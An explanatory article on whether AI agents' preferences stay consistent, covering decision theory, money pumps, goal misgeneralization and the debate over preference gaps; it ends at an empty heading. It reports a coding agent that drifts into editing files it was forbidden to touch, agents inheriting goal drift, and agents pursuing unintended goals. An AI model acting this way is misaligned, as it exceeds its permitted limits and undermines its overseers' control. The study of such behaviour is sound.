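# Checking whether an AI model's objectives are consistent as agents grow stronger and decisions more complex

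## What it means for a model's objectives to be consistent

An AI model's objectives are consistent when its choices do not contradict each other. Researchers check for this in language models, especially in agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the concepts they use come from decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies how preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. Many papers use the term "coherence" for consistency.

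Suppose an assistant can plan a piece of work in three ways, one fast, one thorough and one cheap. It picks fast over thorough, thorough over cheap, and cheap over fast. A user who saw only one of these choices would find nothing wrong with it, but together they form a cycle. When all three plans are on offer, the assistant's preferences can't guide its choice, because for every plan there is another it would pick instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) presents this as one argument against cyclic preferences, on the grounds that preferences should be able to guide a choice.

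### Preferences and utility functions

Philosophers mostly treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while a tradition in economics treats the preference as the choice itself. For AI models, the second definition is safer because it assumes less. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether a model is conscious or feels anything. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are even more careful, saying only that a model behaves as if some ordering produced its choices, without making claims about the mechanism.

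Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A preference is therefore a tendency, and researchers have to decide how strong it must be to count. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations, asked which was worse, and tested whether the choices followed a single ranking. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 passed when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair, and 8 passed when it had to do so at least nine times in ten.

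A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. The assistant with its three plans has no utility function, because fast would need a higher number than thorough, thorough a higher number than cheap, and cheap a higher number than fast. When a utility function does exist, its numbers may represent only the order of preference, in which case 3, 2, 1 works as well as 300, 2, 1. The order is enough for choosing among outcomes that are certain, but when an agent must weigh risks, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

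### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences also determine those gaps. They treated options as lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a software update that works with probability 0.95 and otherwise crashes the server is a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions they placed on preferences.

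Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Someone comparing two investment funds can usually do this, but it is much less clear that anyone can, or should, rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

Transitivity requires that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Likewise, if it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it must find A at least as good as C. A car buyer can violate transitivity by comparing the first pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that transitivity need not hold in such a case. John Broome replies that the value of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with. The assistant above may be doing what the car buyer does, focusing on deadlines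 in one comparison and on the bill in another.

Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water. That sounds hard to deny, yet many people violate independence in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. It uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

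| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because lottery 2 guarantees money, and prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. But the last column is identical within each pair, so by independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, the choice between 1 and 2 is the same as the choice between 3 and 4.

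Continuity requires that, if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People often resist this when A is death and C is gaining ten dollars, yet they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a tiny chance of being killed for a modest reward.

Continuity also lets us assign numerical values to outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a value of 0 and Cardiff a value of 1, Bangkok has a value of 3/4.

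What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is an equivalence. An agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here the O's are the possible outcomes of lottery L and the p's are their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The Allais choices illustrate the equivalence, because no utility function can represent them. With u($0) set at 0, preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 requires the opposite.

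The theorem proves less than people often assume. It does not show that any real agent, human or machine, meets its conditions. An agent that does meet them chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, but it need not calculate expected utilities. The proof also doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating the conditions. That claim rests on separate "money pump" arguments, which have their own assumptions. Because each agent's utility scale has its own zero and unit, comparing two models' utilities cannot show which model wants an outcome more. Nor does the theorem show whether outcomes with high utilities are good.

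### Indifference and preference gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only one of them, indifference. An indifferent agent regards the options as exactly tied, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. For example, someone offered two envelopes with ten dollars in each will not care which they get, but if a dollar is added to either envelope, they will want that one.

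Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse. If one of the losses came with a dollar of compensation, they would most likely still be unable to say. A lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one side is a preference gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness. People disagree about whether that is a fault.

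A tester cannot tell a tie from a gap by asking a single question. A model forced to choose between A and B will pick one, and choices split evenly between them fit either explanation. The tester has to improve one option slightly and ask again.

Mistaking a gap for a tie also produces false alarms. Suppose a model has a gap between A and B, and A+ is A plus a dollar. The model prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. These answers are consistent if both missing preferences are gaps. Reading them as ties would make the answers violate transitivity, since A+ and A would both be exactly as good as B even though A+ is better than A.

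### Training objective, learned objective, behaviour

So far "objective" has meant whatever an agent's choices tend to bring about. The word has other uses for a trained model, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives them separate names. The base objective is the criterion, such as a reward, that training uses to select one model over another. If the trained model works by searching through possible actions for good ones, the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in that search. The behavioral objective is what the model appears to be pursuing, judged from outside.

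Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door is red during training, so an agent that has learned to reach doors behaves the same as one that has learned to reach red things, and earns the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to a door and the second to a red object.

Real agents have done much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes agents that needed one key per box and trained in levels where keys were scarce. In levels full of keys, they kept gathering them long after they had enough for the boxes. The agents were competently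 pursuing a goal that nobody had intended, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

The base objective may itself differ from what the developers wanted. Much of a language model's training is aimed at predicting the next word, which overlaps only partly with giving accurate and helpful answers. Developers also cannot simply infer a learned objective from the training set-up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the link between the two as something to predict and test, using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each placed in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

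A model may also have no learned objective of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. One can still write a behavioral objective that scores 1 if the cap does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise, but anything would perfectly satisfy an objective defined this way from its own behavior. A utility function fitted after the fact is therefore weak evidence unless the tester fixes the options beforehand and checks the function against new choices. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) similarly requires that language models' stated preferences extend to cases outside the original set.

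### Forms of inconsistency

The circle of three plans is the textbook example of inconsistency, and Chawla and colleagues found similar circles in real models. They asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A model with one stable ranking can produce an occasional circle if its answers vary randomly, but the contradictions were too large for that explanation across nearly all the models and tasks in the study. They also remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed. *Incoherent Values?* describes a tighter circle, in which a model prefers A to B and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, yet prefers B to A+.

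A model's choice sometimes depends on how the question is put, even when the change is as irrelevant as swapping two options. When Wasson and colleagues presented the same pairs of moral violations in reverse order, the ranking, or the pattern of violations where there was no ranking, changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the category that Grok had ranked worst of seven became sixth worst. Averaging the answers hid nearly all of these changes and made four of the five models appear to hold neat, similar rankings. Wasson and colleagues recorded the models' choices before any written reasoning, so the 26-of-30 figure may not apply to models that reason first.

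Variation between runs is a separate matter because the wording of the question doesn't change. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnection many times and got a different response nearly every time.

Objectives can also shift during a single long task, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of drift in language-model agents, gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files, respects the limit at first, and gradually starts to edit others. More recent agents drift less. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they kept to the goal of maximising a fund's profits under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued to drift.

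Finally, a model's words, acts and internal states may not match. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that what models say they prefer often differs from what they choose in a detailed scenario. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a gap between what models choose and how well they work for it. Seven models chose between outcomes so consistently that a fitted utility function predicted 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a plain request to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models had room to improve.

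Some measured preferences still hold when a model has to act on them. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose, and found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work. It may matter whether the choice is about the model's next task or a distant event. Zhou and Ackerman's models passed the checks for circular preferences but did not work harder for outcomes they ranked higher, so passing a test for one form of inconsistency does not rule out the others.

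### Consistency, alignment and accuracy

Consistency is about how a model's preferences relate to each other, alignment is about how they relate to what people intend, and accuracy is about how the model's answers relate to the facts. The agent that ran to the coin's old location was misaligned even though its preferences were fully consistent.

Hägele and colleagues measure this difference by splitting a model's error into bias, the part that repeats every time, and variance, the part that changes between runs. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal shows up as bias, while erratic failure, which they compare to an industrial accident, shows up as variance. Measuring bias requires someone to specify the right result. Detecting circular preferences does not, so two people who disagree entirely about what a model should value can still agree that its preferences contradict each other.

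Chawla and colleagues also found circles when they asked their models which of two cities has more people. A circle of three such answers must contain at least one mistake, but answers can be consistent without being accurate. A model that ranked every city in reverse order would never contradict itself, yet it would be wrong about every pair. Factual errors can also look like inconsistent preferences. An assistant with a fixed preference for the cheapest supplier may still switch between two firms if it sometimes uses an old price list.

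Similarly, Wasson and colleagues treat an orderly ranking of values as necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a model weighs moral considerations, since a process with no moral content could produce one. More consistency is also not always safer. *Inherited Goal Drift* observes that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk from deception and manipulation. That limit disappears if agents stop drifting.

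## Why stronger agents and more complex decisions demand more consistency

A contradiction between an agent's preferences does no harm until the agent faces a decision that exposes it. Stronger agents take on decisions with more options, make more of them in a row and spend money or time on each, so a flaw that hardly matters in a chatbot can lead to large losses. This greater need for consistency doesn't imply that stronger agents will become more consistent, which is a much less certain claim.

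### How contradictions multiply

A set of n options contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, and the preferences within any triple can be circular. Ten options give 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 100 options give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Complex work easily produces that many options. A plan with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 versions, which form more than 178 million triples.

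Suppose an agent has a true order, with A above B and B above C, but reverses each pair with a small probability e, independently of the others. Its three answers can then form a circle in two ways:

- It correctly prefers A to B and B to C, but also prefers C to A. The probability is (1−e)(1−e)e.
- It correctly prefers A to C, but also prefers B to A and C to B. The probability is e·e(1−e).

Adding these gives the chance that a triple is circular:

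e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)[(1−e) + e] = e(1−e)

With an error rate of 1%, each triple has a 0.0099 chance of forming a circle. The expected number of circles is 120 × 0.0099, or about 1.2, for 10 options and 161,700 × 0.0099, or about 1,600, for 100 options. We can add the expected counts even though triples that share a pair are not independent.

In both cases the agent is equally careful, and just under 1% of triples are circular. But to keep the expected number of circular triples at 1.2 with 100 options, it could reverse only about one pair in 136,000.

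Most of the 1,600 circles involve options that the agent would never choose anyway, so the count overstates the practical damage. A more useful measure is how often the best option wins all its comparisons, which is 91% of the time with 10 options (0.99⁹) and 37% with 100 (0.99⁹⁹). The agent's chance of picking the best option also depends on how it uses its comparisons. In a knockout tournament among 100 options, the best one has to win at most seven comparisons, and it wins them all at least 93% of the time (0.99⁷).

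The derivation also assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong. A single reversed pair creates one circle for each option that lies between the two in the true order, so swapping neighbours creates none and swapping the best and worst of 100 options creates 98. If an agent errs mainly when two options are nearly equal, it will produce far fewer circles than the formula predicts. If it changes its criterion from one comparison to the next, as the car buyer did, it can produce far more. Chawla and colleagues found that random variation could not explain most models' circles, which suggests that real errors are not just independent slips.

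### Exploitation and waste

The standard demonstration that circular preferences are costly is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Say that the agent starts with an apple and 100 coins, that each improvement is worth more than one coin to it, and that a trader charges a fee of 1 per swap:

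| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 100 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 99 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 98 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 97 |

The agent wanted every swap, but it now has the same fruit as before and three fewer coins. After 33 rounds, it has an apple and one coin. The trader can do this without knowing what the fruit is worth, as long as it knows which fruit the agent prefers in each swap.

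The pump works only if someone offers the swaps in the right order and the agent judges each one in isolation. An agent that remembered starting with an apple, or saw the third swap coming, could refuse to trade. Greater capability may therefore protect an agent from the pump without making its preferences any less circular. The pump also does not show that every violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions leads to losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent with preference gaps can avoid such losses.

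An agent can also waste resources with no trader around. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes three exchanges made by Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She gives eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, a net loss of three apples. Each exchange was reasonable on its own, since an orange might well be worth four apples, or two, or three, but she lost apples because she used all three prices.

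Complex decisions involve many such implicit trade-offs. Another of Arbital's examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $1,000,000 liver transplant would save one life, and a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three. If he buys the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved more lives with less money. An agent that divides a computing budget among dozens of jobs, or a week among dozens of repairs, can make the same mistake, which is hard to spot because the two choices may be days apart.

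### Longer tasks and less supervision

Agents now do tasks long enough for such losses to build up. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

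A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A task that is long in this sense has parts that depend on each other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only given the earlier attempts. An agent that puts speed first in one repair and reliability first in the next can undo its own work, which couldn't happen with the separate maths problems.

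People also step in less often. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed without intervention 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. When people intervene less, they have fewer chances to notice that an agent has started working against its earlier choices.

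More than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI also averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, The Rundown AI reports. If a model's priorities vary from run to run, four copies working on the same project may pursue different goals, even if each is consistent within its own run.

### Predicting choices in new situations

Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, so people who delegate to it have to extrapolate from the choices they have seen. According to *Incoherent Values?*, trusting an agent therefore requires that its values be reasonable and consistent enough that its choice in one situation helps predict its choice in a related one. An agent could choose acceptably in every test and still fail the consistency requirement, and then the tests would be little help in predicting what it will do next.

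If an agent's preferences are transitive and its answers free of noise, a tester can rank 100 options with at most 573 well-chosen comparisons, using merge sort, a standard sorting method. The tester can then infer the agent's preferences for the remaining 4,377 or more of the 4,950 possible pairs. If the preferences are circular, the tester cannot rely on any of those inferences, and the ranking may depend on which pairs the tester compared first.

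An agent with transitive preferences can still be hard to predict. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) imagines a buyer that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. These preferences don't contradict each other, because a red ball on a Tuesday counts as a different option from a red ball on another day. But anyone who tested the buyer on a Wednesday would predict its Tuesday purchases wrongly. Someone who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball might find that their agent had paid $15. To delegate safely, people need an agent's values to depend on features of the situation that those people know about and can test.

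Consistency matters most where nobody can easily check the result. A coding agent whose program must pass a fixed set of tests has little room to act on its preferences. If it instead chooses which research question deserves a month of computing time, its preferences may determine the choice. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which gives people a reason to delegate more of them.

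### Omohundro's argument for self-correction

The argument so far is that capable agents need consistency. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that they would also acquire it. He explained his reasoning in a talk that year, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

The need for consistency starts with systems that can modify themselves. A system that improves its own algorithms benefits for the rest of its existence, but if a modification slightly alters its goals, it will do worse by its current goals for just as long. It therefore has good reason to work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. That includes deciding how to weigh them against each other, since even a chess machine might also have to play checkers. A utility function is one way to record those weights.

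Omohundro then considered how rivals can exploit inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy. Rivals benefit from finding such weaknesses, so economic competition and natural selection tend to remove them. But competition acts only on weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting. A system that can examine its own structure could also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all if that didn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

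The condition about computational resources matters because, as Arbital concedes, complicated problems usually have too many possibilities for an agent to compute a perfectly consistent answer. Having more options leads an agent into more contradictions and also makes them harder to find. Omohundro also treated it as proven that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show that.

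Self-improvement was hypothetical in 2008 and is now partly real. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. Claude is helping to build its successor under supervision, which is still far from inspecting and rewriting its own preferences.

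### Three sources of pressure

Grace defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's. Arguments such as the money pump cannot change an agent by themselves, but the incentives they describe might. The agent may have reason to correct itself, its makers may have reason to select or design more consistent agents, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

An agent can correct its own inconsistent preferences only under demanding conditions, four of which AI Impacts lists. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is hard when it involves the relation between many preferences. The likely loss from the inconsistency must be large enough to matter. The prospect of that loss must move the agent towards consistency. Finally, the agent must be able to change its own preferences. A language model generally can't do this when its developers control its training, however well it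 understands its own contradictions.

An agent's makers can select for consistency even if the agent doesn't notice its contradictions or want to fix them. A company whose purchasing agent keeps spending money and getting nothing in return will want to retrain it. But AI Impacts doubts that makers pursue consistency as a separate goal, because they mainly want the agent's preferences to match their own. They will probably remove the contradictions that hurt the results they measure, and may leave the rest.

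Competition pushes agents toward consistency when one agent can profit from another's mistakes or wastes less. This pressure could be weak in a market where most agents run on the same few models, since competitors would share the same contradictions and none would fall behind because of them. Grace expects selection and competition to resemble self-correction but worked out only self-correction in any detail.

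She also does not settle how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. There is even some evidence that smarter AI systems look less consistent.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that even if advanced agents do become consistent, this would tell us nothing about how they behave. In Grace's account of the objection, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximizes a function tailored to its twitches, like the one for the bottle cap. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has not fallen for a money pump, because they may have wanted to visit Paris and come home. Similarly, the agent with the apple may enjoy swapping fruit. If consistency is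 compatible with all behaviour, it can't imply that an agent will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerously.

Grace accepts that consistency rules out no behaviour, but replies that it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that an agent is not consistent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Whether the agent is consistent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

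She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

In an AI version of the example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes, which is worse than the original $5 deal. The assistant may just like agreeing to offers, in which case it has done well by its own standards. But if it wants the user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has failed by its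 own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace argues that becoming more consistent would probably make an agent pursue its goals more effectively. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing some elaborate sequence of trades. It would want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities gets less done than it would under any one of them. She concludes that pressure towards consistency also increases risk, at least weakly, because an agent with a bad goal would pursue it more forcefully.

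Grace's reply assumes that the agent has internal preferences distinct from its behaviour. She admits that it is unclear what these would be, and that an agent without them may be under no such pressure. Shah's objection therefore still applies to anyone who has only a record of behaviour. We can't tell from the assistant's three purchases whether it is confused or agreeable. To find out, a tester would have to look inside it or offer it new choices where a preference for agreeing and a concern for the user's money lead to different answers.

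### Which way an inconsistent agent would change

Grace also doubts that a truly inconsistent agent has reason, by its own values, to become more consistent. An agent that considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2 will pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. It ends up with a dollar less, but both trades were fair by its own valuations, so it could just as well conclude that the dollar didn't matter. AI Impacts notes that an agent with circular preferences might similarly infer that losing money is good, because the loss amounts to a series of exchanges that are each good.

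In practice an agent will probably not reason like that. Its preference for having more money affects many of its other choices, so giving it up would disrupt far more than correcting the price of an apple. But this assumes that the agent wants to change as little as possible, which the money pump argument does not require.

There can be several ways to make inconsistent preferences consistent, even with the smallest possible change. The assistant that prefers a fast plan to a thorough one, a thorough plan to a cheap one, and a cheap plan to a fast one can remove the inconsistency by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first makes the thorough plan its top choice, reversing the second makes it the cheap plan, and reversing the third makes it the fast plan. All three changes make the assistant equally consistent, but each gives it a different objective. Its developers can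 choose between them based on what they want, provided that their own preferences about the plans aren't also circular.

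## Deciding which consistency conditions to require

When a model violates a consistency condition, the tester still has to decide whether that is a fault. A circle of preferences is hard to defend, but a preference gap may be a reasonable response to two very different options, and some researchers want to train agents to have such gaps. Much of the older writing on AI safety treats a violation of any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions as a fault, on the grounds that the agent will end up acting against its own preferences.

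### What the theorems assume

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people had cited for years to show that every agent which doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and argued that none of them proves it.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem, in which he derived probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of taking them as given, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had. But he too began with a list of conditions on preferences, and his theorem does not establish what happens to an agent that violates them.

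The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy, meaning a rule for acting on observations, is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probability to every possible circumstance. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences is doing anything wrong. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept a guaranteed loss, but these arguments restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

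One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, and p(X, Y) is the most it would pay to move from X to Y. A negative price means the agent must receive payment to move. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Otherwise p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) is positive, and a trader can collect that sum each time the agent completes the cycle.

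Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The proof also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every swap. The two ended up agreeing on the mathematics but not on whether earlier authors had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated. A tester has to state the assumption, because completeness is the condition most in dispute.

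### The money pump against preference gaps

Even without a theorem, there could be a money pump for each condition. The pump against preference gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, takes two trades. Suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and a dollar (A). It can swap them for a long-lost wedding album (B), and then swap the album for the egg without the dollar (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preference gap between B and each of them.

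The agent may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It then has only the egg, when it could have kept the dollar as well. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, it makes both swaps a quarter of the time.

This pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences, where the agent wants every swap, because here the agent could refuse either swap without going against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent following this policy may still trade the egg and the dollar for the album, but it will then keep the album.

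The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have kept A, because giving it up could lead only to something worse.

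Real agents often don't know which trades are coming. An agent might give up A to get a better offer, which the seller then withdraws. Every remaining option may be worse than A, so the policy forbids them all. Thornley would blame the loss on the agent's lack of knowledge, not on its preferences. The policy also requires remembering past offers, so an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can't follow it across sessions.

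Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives the most extensive money-pump defence of the four conditions, objects to such policies because he holds that a rational preference between two options can't depend on what happened earlier. On his view, whether to swap the album for the egg should depend only on the album and the egg, not on a dollar that is no longer on offer.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little whether such an agent is irrational in Gustafsson's sense. Thornley argues that people who build agents need to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that this agent clearly can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take the success of such policies as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle itself.

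Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so doubts about completeness extend to them. His money-pump argument against cyclic strict preferences still works without completeness, but his argument for full transitivity, which also covers ties, does not.

### Petersen's rule for agents with gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that preference gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. Petersen (2023) disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He replaces transitivity with a weaker condition that allows no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements to contain a strict preference. An agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but can't compare A with C violates transitivity but meets the weaker condition. Preferences meet this condition exactly when filling in the gaps could produce a complete, transitive ranking.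 According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists think rationality requires no more than this.

Under Petersen's rule, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice and picks one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is never forced to take a sure loss and never ends up with one through choices its preferences permit but do not require. The result also covers uncertain outcomes. If the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end, the result holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent would do afterwards.

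One worry is that an agent with preference gaps, meaning pairs of options it cannot rank, will lose them as each choice commits it further, until it behaves as if it had ranked everything. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but its choice was still arbitrary. For agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, he proves that no gaps close unless new options appear, and that even then only a limited number can. A tester who starts watching when the mule is halfway to the hay will record a preference it doesn't have, so tests for gaps must start before the agent has made any choices.

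### Whether full consistency is worth its cost

The philosopher Adam Bales concludes that the drawbacks of maximizing expected utility probably outweigh the benefits for an advanced agent. To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone has to know them, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the trades. For example, someone who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit an agent's circular preferences about it. Lies, threats and better knowledge of the market are more common ways to exploit someone, and consistency doesn't protect against them.

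Training a model to meet consistency conditions takes effort that could have gone into something else, such as better financial reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that meet the conditions. Bales adds that an agent with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will spend resources on getting A where the original would rather have C.

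Company boards show that organizations can do well without full consistency. Suppose a board has three members, and Alice ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other advantages.

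Bales counts only the losses that an exploiter could cause, not waste like the hospital administrator's. But Bales accepts that competitive pressure will push agents towards consistency, especially in situations they often meet. Testers also have most reason to require consistency in those situations.

Continuity has the weakest support of the four conditions, because nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and will also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or an even smaller one. Those payments may be a poor use of money, but they aren't a guaranteed loss, because each one buys a small reduction in risk.

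### Consistency within a role

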